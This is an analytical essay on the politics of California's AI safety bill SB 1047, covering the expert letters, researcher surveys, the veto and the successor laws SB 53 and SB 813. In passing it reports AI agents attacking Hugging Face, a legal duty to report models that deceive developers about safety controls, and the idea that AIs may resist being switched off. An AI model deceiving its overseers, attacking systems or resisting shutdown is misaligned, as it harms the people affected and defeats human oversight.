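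The researchers wanted to explain "emergent abilities", skills that large language models seem to develop without being trained for them, such as answering questions about social situations. Some earlier researchers had concluded that models came to understand such situations as they grew. The team from Bath and Darmstadt tested another explanation, in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from instructions or a few examples in the user's message.

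The University of Bath describes thousands of experiments on tasks that were new to the models. The researchers found that in-context learning, memory and skill with language could together explain the models' abilities and limitations. They found no sign that complex reasoning had emerged by itself. They concluded that models would remain controllable and were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew.

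One of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, drew a political conclusion that suited NetChoice. He said it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats". NetChoice and its allies had therefore not invented the connection between the study and regulation. But the study does not support their claim that the harms covered by SB 1047 were theoretical, for several reasons:

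- The bill was mainly about misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can give the model instructions and examples, so in-context learning is exactly the ability that the criminal needs. The university's own press release acknowledged that people could still misuse the technology.
- A disaster can kill thousands of people or cost $500 million without threatening humanity's existence.
- The researchers tested existing models, whereas the bill covered only models larger than any then in use.
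- Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

The study is more relevant to the professors' warning about autonomous agents. Tayyar Madabushi said it was not valid to fear that a model would "go away and do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". That was a reasonable conclusion from his experiments, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something much like what he described.

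Lofgren and Eshoo wrote in a footnote to their letter of 19 August that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of emergent capabilities. They cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues, who argued that sudden jumps in ability often result from how researchers score a test.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model has to get every step right. If it has the same chance p of getting each step right, its chance of completing the task is p^10:

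| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |

A researcher who scores each step sees steady progress, while one who scores only completed tasks sees almost no ability and then sudden success. If Schaeffer and his colleagues are right, dangerous abilities may be easier to predict than people had feared, which would make safety tests more useful.

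But the abilities are still real despite their argument. For public safety, whether a model completes the whole task is usually the better measure, because an attacker who must complete ten steps gains almost nothing from a model that gets half of them right but a great deal from one that gets nine out of ten right.

"Debunked" was also too strong a word. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci reviewed the later research in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that changing the measure smooths out some of the jumps but not all. Researchers still disagree about what should count as an emergent ability. The review also covers reasoning models, which developers train further by rewarding successful solutions to problems. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, a month after the Bath study, so the study's prediction about complex reasoning quickly went out of date.

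### Who stood to gain?

Supporters of the bill often pointed to their opponents' financial interests. Lovely reported in August that Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in Li's billion-dollar startup, and that Fortune had not told its readers. The magazine did disclose that Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's reply. It should have disclosed the investment too, since Andreessen Horowitz was leading the campaign against SB 1047 and Li was repeating several of its arguments.

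Lovely also questioned the interests of Lofgren, who had accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital investors, and whose daughter worked on Google's legal team. Lofgren also represented much of Silicon Valley and may have opposed the bill because many of her voters worked in the industry. Fortune mentioned that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter Christine for it. Pelosi told the radio station KQED that her opposition to the bill had "nothing to do with elections".

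LeCun had the most obvious interest, as chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill and published the weights of its models. But some evidence suggests he was expressing his own opinion. In November 2025, Olson (2025) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that LeCun was leaving Meta after 12 years to start his own company, and described him as a scientist who thought the large technology companies were pursuing the wrong kind of AI. Someone who merely repeated his employer's views would have been less likely to leave over such a disagreement. His job may still have affected which risks he noticed.

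Opponents made the same kind of accusation about the bill's supporters. Goldman reported that, besides the links between the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy, they pointed to groups funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. One signer of the veto letter claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but did not name any. Another told Newsom to ignore "dogmatic thought leaders that make their livings by inspiring fear". This was a poor description of Hinton, who had given up his job at Google to speak more freely about AI.

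Ng was suspicious of the large AI companies and wrote that some developers of closed models had lobbied for regulation because they did not want to compete with free open-source software. Such companies may exist, but they did not generally support SB 1047. Lovely noted in mid-August that none of the major AI companies backed the bill and that Google and Meta opposed it strongly. Anthropic came closest to supporting it, but only after Wiener had amended it.

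Lofgren and Eshoo raised a more plausible version of this worry. If only a few large companies had to comply with the bill, they wrote, those companies might gain influence over the officials who regulated them. This could happen even if the companies had opposed the law at first. Neither the August letter nor the academics' letter addresses this risk.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company, which was a good reason to check her claim about the kill switch. The claim was wrong, but it would have been wrong even if she had never founded a company. Lofgren's donors were likewise a reason to read her letter carefully, and she was largely right about the state of safety testing.

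## What can a legislator infer when eminent experts disagree?

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate offered famous names, so a legislator with no training in AI had to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied this problem of a novice facing two rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use without becoming an expert:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
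2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials;
4. interests and biases that might distort an expert's view;
5. the expert's past record of right and wrong answers.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson proposes similar tests for citizens. She asks whether scientists have the relevant expertise, whether they are honest, whether they respond to criticism and whether the trustworthy ones agree. In her view, anyone with a high school education and access to the web can find this out. Her main example is climate change, where nearly all the specialists agree. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach such a consensus.

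Other philosophers doubt that such tests work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that they do not reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement, and Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why an expert's opinion should count as evidence at all. But legislators have to vote, and if they suspend judgement about the danger of AI and do nothing, they have chosen to keep the existing law. In that position, imperfect tests are better than none, as long as legislators apply them to both sides.

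### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

Goldman distinguishes "esoteric" statements, which only experts can assess, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can check. How soon a model might help someone make a weapon was an esoteric question in 2024. What the shutdown clause required was exoteric, because any legislator could read it and see that Li had misdescribed it. Goldman also says a novice can judge experts by whether they answer each other's objections, since an expert who can meet every challenge probably knows more. Bengio did well against Li on this test. But the four professors did not estimate what the bill would cost, which was one of the opponents' main complaints.

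Anderson considers it a bad sign when an expert keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Lofgren does fairly well on this test, since her second letter credited Wiener for his changes and made a new argument.

Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to the top three. Major prizes help to identify people at the highest level, and citation counts help to identify those at the second-highest. The ranking does little to separate the two sides, since LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Russell, Li and Ng are all prominent in AI research. But it gives less weight to the founders and investors who made up much of the veto letter's list of signatories, and to the doctoral students in unrelated fields who signed the academics' letter.

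A citation count shows how often other researchers have used someone's work. Hinton's and Bengio's counts are good evidence that they understand how neural networks learn, but poor evidence about whether a terrorist group could turn a chatbot's advice into a working virus, which depends more on biology and on the group itself. Prizes have the same limitation. Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics nine days after the veto, for research he had begun in the 1980s, but the prize did not make his forecasts more reliable.

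To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Only 5 percent of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits. By this test, a legislator has reason to discount LeCun's view because he works at Meta, and Li's because Andreessen Horowitz invested in her startup. The four professors had no comparable financial interest that is publicly known.

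But Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. Russell directs a centre for AI safety research, and politicians who fear a catastrophe are more likely to pay for such work. His interest is weaker than that of someone on the payroll of a company the bill would have regulated. The 37 signatories whose employers opposed the bill do best on this test, since they had something to lose by signing.

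Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best test. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. The leading AI scientists have mixed records. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks after most of their colleagues had given up on them, and they were right. But in 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, and hospitals still needed radiologists long after that. LeCun said in a 2022 interview that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly.

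Nobody had a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none had happened. The closest substitute is a record of predicting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly new to the field, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores and too low on revenue growth, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore be good at predicting what models will be able to do. This does not show that they are good at predicting catastrophes, or that Hinton is as good a forecaster as they are.

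### Why more signatures add so little

The campaign relied most on agreement among experts, which is easy to overrate. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next models will pose a serious risk of critical harm. Suppose also that a well-informed researcher would endorse this claim 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent if it is false. An endorsement is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67 percent. A second researcher who reached the same view separately doubles the odds again, to 4:1, or 80 percent.

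Now suppose the second researcher is a former student of the first and adopts the teacher's opinion 70 percent of the time, whether the teacher is right or wrong. The second endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.7, or 1, so the probability stays at 67 percent. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion can raise the probability without being completely independent, but only if the second researcher is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

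Most of the signatories were probably somewhere between these two cases. They had read many of the same papers, 28 of the 81 academics gave a position or place of study at Berkeley, and three of the four professors had written the *Science* article together. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n people each make an equally good estimate and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

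n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0 the errors are unrelated, and with a correlation of 1 everyone makes the same mistake.

| People | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (August letter) | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 81 (academics' letter) | 81 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 193 (most possible across all four documents) | 193 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between these signatories' opinions, and a signature is cruder than an estimate. But with any positive correlation, each additional signatory adds less than the one before, because the group can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent opinions. If ρ is 0.3, going from 4 signatories to 81 adds about one independent opinion.

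The opponents also offered fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Nine members of Congress relied on Li's article, so a legislator who had already read it learned almost nothing more about AI from them.

Russell's support adds more than that of another neural network researcher, because he made his name outside that field and his main worry, that people will give machines badly specified goals, grew out of his own work. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory and still disagreed with him about the danger. Their shared background evidently did not determine their views, so Hinton and Bengio were probably not just repeating what everyone around them believed. For the same reason, LeCun's dissent is also evidence against their conclusion.

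A legislator can also infer very little from the number of signatures about how many researchers agree. About 20,000 people publish at the leading AI conferences and journals in a year, and the 81 signatories are equal to 0.4 percent of that number. Organisers could have found 81 supporters whether 5 percent or 60 percent of the field agreed with them, and nobody published the number who declined to sign. The same is true of the opponents' letter urging a veto.

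Interviews can mislead in this way too. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent and another at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade itself called the sample unrepresentative. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented.

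### What surveys of AI researchers show

A survey is a better measure of opinion because the organisers invite people without knowing what they think. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, it found email addresses for 92 percent of the authors at six leading venues and gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. It published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047. This is probably the survey that Wiener's office cited without naming, since the figures match.

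AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the next round. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they reflect opinion soon after the veto. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details of the later survey in the table.

| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2024 | September 2026 |
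| Email addresses | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580, after removing people invited by mistake |
| Response rate | About 14% | About 10% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

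The researchers disagreed widely. In the later survey, 51 percent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of them still saw at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts showed AI researchers an excerpt from an argument by Russell, one of the letters' signatories, that advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 percent said the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But half thought it unlikely that AI would suddenly improve itself far beyond human abilities, as a related argument predicts.

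These survey results contradict both the claim that only a fringe worries about catastrophe and any suggestion that the field had agreed the risk was high. The academics' cautious statement that the risk was "real" fits the results better than either extreme.

Critics have attacked the surveys on several grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking researchers for the odds of extinction encourages the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers replied that they had used four differently worded questions in 2023. The median answer was 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. Their reply addresses concerns about the wording of one question better than it addresses the objection that all four mention extinction.

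The low response rate is a bigger problem. When Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed the 100 most cited people in AI more than a decade ago, they warned in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everyone replied (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller 2025). AI Impacts heard from one in ten. If researchers who saw at least a 10 percent risk were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field would be about 34 percent instead of 51 percent. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be about 68 percent. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it could not compare the opinions of those who replied with the opinions of those who didn't.

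The surveys also had some connection to the campaign. The acknowledgements in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* include Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed two of the letters. They are two of many people named, and nothing suggests that they influenced the results.

Even a perfect survey would show only what researchers believe. The organisers pointed out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and the answers partly support this. Machines that can do every task better than people could presumably take over every occupation, but the researchers in the later survey expected the second ability to come 56 years after the first. AI Impacts did not ask about SB 1047 or about disasters of $500 million, which are much more likely than extinction. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented,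 because those companies now publish less.

For a paper published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to study why they disagree about catastrophe. He found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may not have studied them because they find them weak.

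In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on an attempt to bring 11 forecasters worried about AI and 11 sceptics closer together. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, both little changed. A legislator therefore cannot expect another open letter to settle the matter.

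By Anderson's standard, then, there was no consensus on the size of the risk. Besides surveys, she suggests looking for reports by a field's leading scientists. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that its contributors still disagreed about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), does not claim to represent the views of its chair or any other contributor, so it does not show that its contributors agree with Bengio about regulation.

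### Three questions in one letter

The signatories asked legislators to accept three things together: that the risk was serious, that SB 1047 would reduce it, and that the reduction was worth the cost. Suppose a legislator is 70 percent sure of the first, 60 percent sure of the second if the first is true, and 60 percent sure of the third if both are true. The chance that the whole argument is right is

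0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

If Hinton persuades the legislator that the risk is certainly serious, this figure rises to 0.36. It can rise further only if someone gives the legislator better reasons to believe in the bill itself, so the most famous signatories could achieve little on their own. A legislator might still reasonably vote for the bill, because a catastrophe would do so much harm.

Computer scientists can help most with estimating the size of the risk, because they know how fast models are improving and how models fail. Even here they need biologists, security engineers and people who study terrorism to explain what an attacker would need besides a model.

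Whether the bill would have reduced the risk is largely a question about law and how companies respond to it. Lessig's signature mattered because a legislator would have had little reason to trust the August letter on licensing or strict liability if only the three computer scientists had signed it. But Lessig is not a specialist in accident law, and specialists such as Weil and Ramakrishnan disagreed about how liability would work for AI.

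*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a rough idea of what experts expect from safety measures in general. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They estimated that, without new measures, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five did. Those five included dangerous capabilities and a category for weapons and cyberattacks, which were the main concerns of SB 1047. The experts evidently thought that regulation and other precautions could help, but that the dangers the bill addressed would be among the hardest to reduce.

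However, their numbers deserve some suspicion. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the ratings imply a lower figure, but it is still surprisingly high.

Economists can estimate what the bill would have cost companies and open-source developers, but nobody is an expert on how much of that cost Californians should accept for a smaller chance of mass casualties. Hinton's answer to that question deserves no more weight than a voter's. Anderson writes that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements, and that ordinary people in a democracy may criticise the values behind scientific work.

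### Do endorsements cost scientists trust?

Scientists who take sides may lose some of the trust that makes their support valuable. The best-known evidence concerns the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment published in 2023, the economist Floyd Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told a random selection of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement had altered anyone's opinion of the candidates.

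Supporting a bill is different from supporting a candidate, and scientists can apparently advocate a policy without losing trust, though some policies are riskier to endorse than others. In an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues published in 2017, Americans read a post by a fictional climate scientist. They found him equally credible whether he reported findings or called for action on climate change, including limits on emissions from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations.

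Less trust was probably at stake in California than in the *Nature* case. SB 1047 did not divide people neatly by party, since Wiener, Newsom, Lofgren and Pelosi were all Democrats and Elon Musk supported the bill. The academics also signed as individuals, not on behalf of their universities. Nobody seems to have measured whether the letters changed anyone's trust in AI researchers or any legislator's vote.

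## Did the letters change what California enacted?

No one has measured the letters' influence directly, so the best evidence of it is the decisions that followed. Legislators amended SB 1047 in August 2024, mainly to meet requests from industry, and then passed it. Newsom vetoed it, consulted experts of his own and signed two much milder bills, one in 2025 and one in 2026. The scientists may have influenced any of these decisions, but there is little public proof that they did.

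### Who shaped the August amendments?

Fifteen days before the four professors wrote, Anthropic sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", under which developers would have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it and have an incentive to make it work.

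Anthropic objected mainly to officials enforcing detailed standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might require the wrong ones. It gave the example of its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. They still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Wicks's committee passed the bill on 15 August with Wiener's amendments. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin wrote it for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results.

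| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Granted, but an existing state agency took over its main tasks |
| Limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Granted for the largest penalties, but not for injunctions |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Remove the threat of prosecution for perjury | Granted |
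| Drop the public price list | Granted |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted, with a $10 million minimum |
| Stop requiring computing companies to check their customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about a safety plan or a failure to follow it | Refused, although contractors' own duties became lighter |

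In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, Wiener said the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but included a number of very reasonable ones.

The professors had made a much less specific request, that legislators keep the bill's basic measures. Legislators did keep the safety plan, the testing and the whistleblower protections. The whistleblower protections are the best evidence of the professors' influence, because the professors had praised them and Anthropic had tried to narrow them and failed.

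Even this evidence is weak. Several unions supported SB 1047, and unions have their own reasons to want protection for employees who speak out. Legislators also kept the customer checks, which the professors had not singled out, so Wiener was evidently willing to refuse Anthropic without the professors' help. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* covered both the professors' letter and the amendments, but it linked the amendments to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic", not to the letter.

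Some changes did give experts more power. The board that would oversee the rules grew from five members to nine, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The state would also write binding rules for auditors and could fine those who knowingly misled the public. Anthropic feared the new auditing rules could distract auditors from the main safety issues. Calvin credited "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" for the amendments as a whole, without naming any academics.

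### The final votes

Wiener often cited Hinton and Bengio, but he had written the bill and needed no persuading. Examples of legislators they persuaded are harder to find.

The Republican Assembly member Devon Mathis gave a different reason for voting yes. "You have to put guardrails," he said before the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). In ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, he said it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something". Someone could hold that view without knowing about the scientists. The Los Angeles Times also quoted Bengio from a media briefing that week, but it quoted no legislator who gave the scientists' warnings as a reason to vote for the bill.

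Legislators had little time to cite anyone on the floor. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists 15 minutes of discussion in the Assembly on 28 August and two minutes in the Senate the next day. Committees had spent longer on the bill, including 55 minutes on 18 June and 42 minutes on 2 July, but both hearings were before the August letter.

The bill won 48 votes in the Assembly, where it needed 41 of the 80 members, so the letters decided the result there only if at least eight members voted yes because of them. In the Senate, support fell from 32–1 in May to 30–9 in August, even though legislators had made the bill milder in between and the professors had written in its favour. The opponents' campaign apparently won over more senators than the August letter did, if the letter won over any.

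### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom discussed the bill at a Salesforce conference on 17 September, eight days after the last of the four appeals. According to Bloomberg (2024), he worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said of California, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, much as Lofgren had in her letter to Wiener.

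Newsom was speaking with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Their friendship does not show that Benioff influenced the veto. In the same conversation, Newsom said he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to deal with the more extreme concerns about AI, which he thought many people shared.

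In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, issued on 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the state might need to act without Congress. But the scientists had not necessarily persuaded him, since he had already ordered state agencies in September 2023 to study how AI might threaten critical infrastructure.

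He then gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become equally dangerous. The public could therefore gain "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model, so strict standards applied "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

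The first objection was reasonable, and cheaper models such as DeepSeek's R1 soon made it stronger. But a law covering smaller models would have burdened more companies, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about a chilling effect.

The second objection fits some AI laws better than this one. It makes sense to regulate software that diagnoses patients more strictly than software that recommends films. But SB 1047 was mainly about dangers like a terrorist getting help from an ordinary chatbot that no hospital or power company uses.

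Newsom's third objection exposed a real gap in the letters, since none of the four groups had given him data. Anthropic had at least given him a more specific warning, predicting in its August letter that serious misuse of AI could come "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". It based this partly on its work with experts in biological defence and cybersecurity. Newsom vetoed the bill despite qualified approval from Anthropic, a company that would have had to obey it.

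Newsom named none of the scientists on either side in his veto message, so it does not show how much weight he gave their views. His public remarks suggest he cared a good deal about keeping the AI industry in California, and better evidence of danger might not have changed his mind.

According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener called doubts about the bill's empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom's office should have raised its objections while legislators could still change the text. His complaint about procedure was fair, but it did not supply the missing analysis.

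The four professors were almost absent from the campaign's immediate response to the veto. The release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action quoted none of them, and Wiener's office reused Hinton's statement from February. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, angrily blamed "furious lobbying" by companies that wanted to be "accountable to no one" (*Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, 2024).

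### The governor's own experts

Like Wiener, Newsom relied on famous experts, but he chose different ones. On the day of the veto, he announced that three people would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) called Li the "godmother of AI", the nickname the bill's opponents had used.

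Newsom's choice of Li is the clearest sign that the letters had not persuaded him. If he had found Hinton and Bengio more convincing, he probably would not have left them out and given a leading role to their best-known opponent. But he did include people who took serious dangers into account. Cuéllar spoke of "real risks" and Chayes of protecting people from "grave harms".

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency service to assess threats from AI to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. The scientists had warned about such threats. But SB 896 wrote parts of Newsom's own 2023 executive order into law, so it is poor evidence that he was responding to the scientists.

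The three experts' working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Li and her colleagues did not endorse any bill, but they recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify", in which companies explain their safety practices and outsiders can check them. They mainly proposed public information about safety plans and tests, independent evaluation, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They considered computing power a useful threshold for regulation, best combined with other measures.

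These proposals overlap heavily with SB 1047. The largest difference was that the working group did not recommend the bill's liability rule on damages for a catastrophe.

The working group acknowledged Bengio and Lessig as reviewers and relied heavily on Bengio's international report. This is better evidence of scientific influence than anything connected with the letters. It also fits Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He had asked for an analysis of the evidence, and Bengio's report provided much of it, whereas the August letter had given only Bengio's conclusion.

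### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) published a statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes with the announcement. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which Wiener's office issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, presented it as enacting the working group's recommendations.

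| What the letters had praised | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Required before release, for the risk of critical harm | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and what they found |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care required, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Companies follow a published plan of their own; no ban on risky releases |
| Liability | Possible damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care | No new liability for harm; fines for breaking the act itself |
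| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |

SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections in a narrower form, and kept testing and safeguards mostly as duties to make a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. It dropped the liability for disasters that the academics had defended at length, as well as the compulsory yearly audit. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whereas a first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $15 million for a model that cost $150 million to train.

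SB 53 was stronger than its predecessor in one respect: it requires companies to report a model that deceives them about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener's office called this a world first. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had long warned of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so the requirement reflects one of their central concerns, although they had not asked for it in the August letter.

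In signing SB 53, Newsom also accepted a threshold based on scale. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in SB 1047, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither bill would cover a small, specialised model, even a very dangerous one. Newsom's objection to size thresholds was therefore probably not decisive in 2024, unless the working group's qualified support for them later changed his mind.

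SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's proposals of July 2024 than to the scientists' letters. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own plans, with early enforcement mainly against those that had no plan, ignored their plan or lied about it. It also asked that companies get 15 days to report incidents, which Wiener refused in 2024 but accepted in SB 53. But Anthropic had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt "very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. The state left out a provision that both Anthropic and the academics had supported.

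It is hard to tell why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. By September 2025, models had become more capable, his own experts had published their report, and Wiener had removed the most expensive duties. Any or all of these changes could explain his decision. The letters could have contributed to the first two only indirectly, by keeping attention on the danger.

Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted only one of the four professors, Russell, in its release. He urged Newsom to sign SB 53 and repeated the August letter's line that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The absence of Hinton, Bengio and Lessig from one release does not show that they opposed the bill or cared less about it.

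### The same four professors on SB 813

On 17 April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig signed another joint letter to California's lawmakers, this time supporting Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Fathom (2025), the organisation that sponsored the bill, published the letter. The letter's 21 signatories also included Aguirre and Mark Nitzberg, who had also signed the academics' letter for SB 1047.

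Under SB 813 as it then stood, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to write safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Developers would not have to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if the developer of a certified model was sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the person suing could try to prove otherwise.

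This was a considerable change from 2024, when the four professors had called SB 1047's compulsory duties the "bare minimum". Eight months later they praised a system that was "entirely voluntary". They had supported a bill that exposed careless developers to damages, and now supported one that would have protected certified developers in court. The signatories explained that traditional agencies would struggle to keep up with AI and that private experts could update their standards faster, but many of them also thought "more has to be done". After the veto, they may have preferred a modest law to none.

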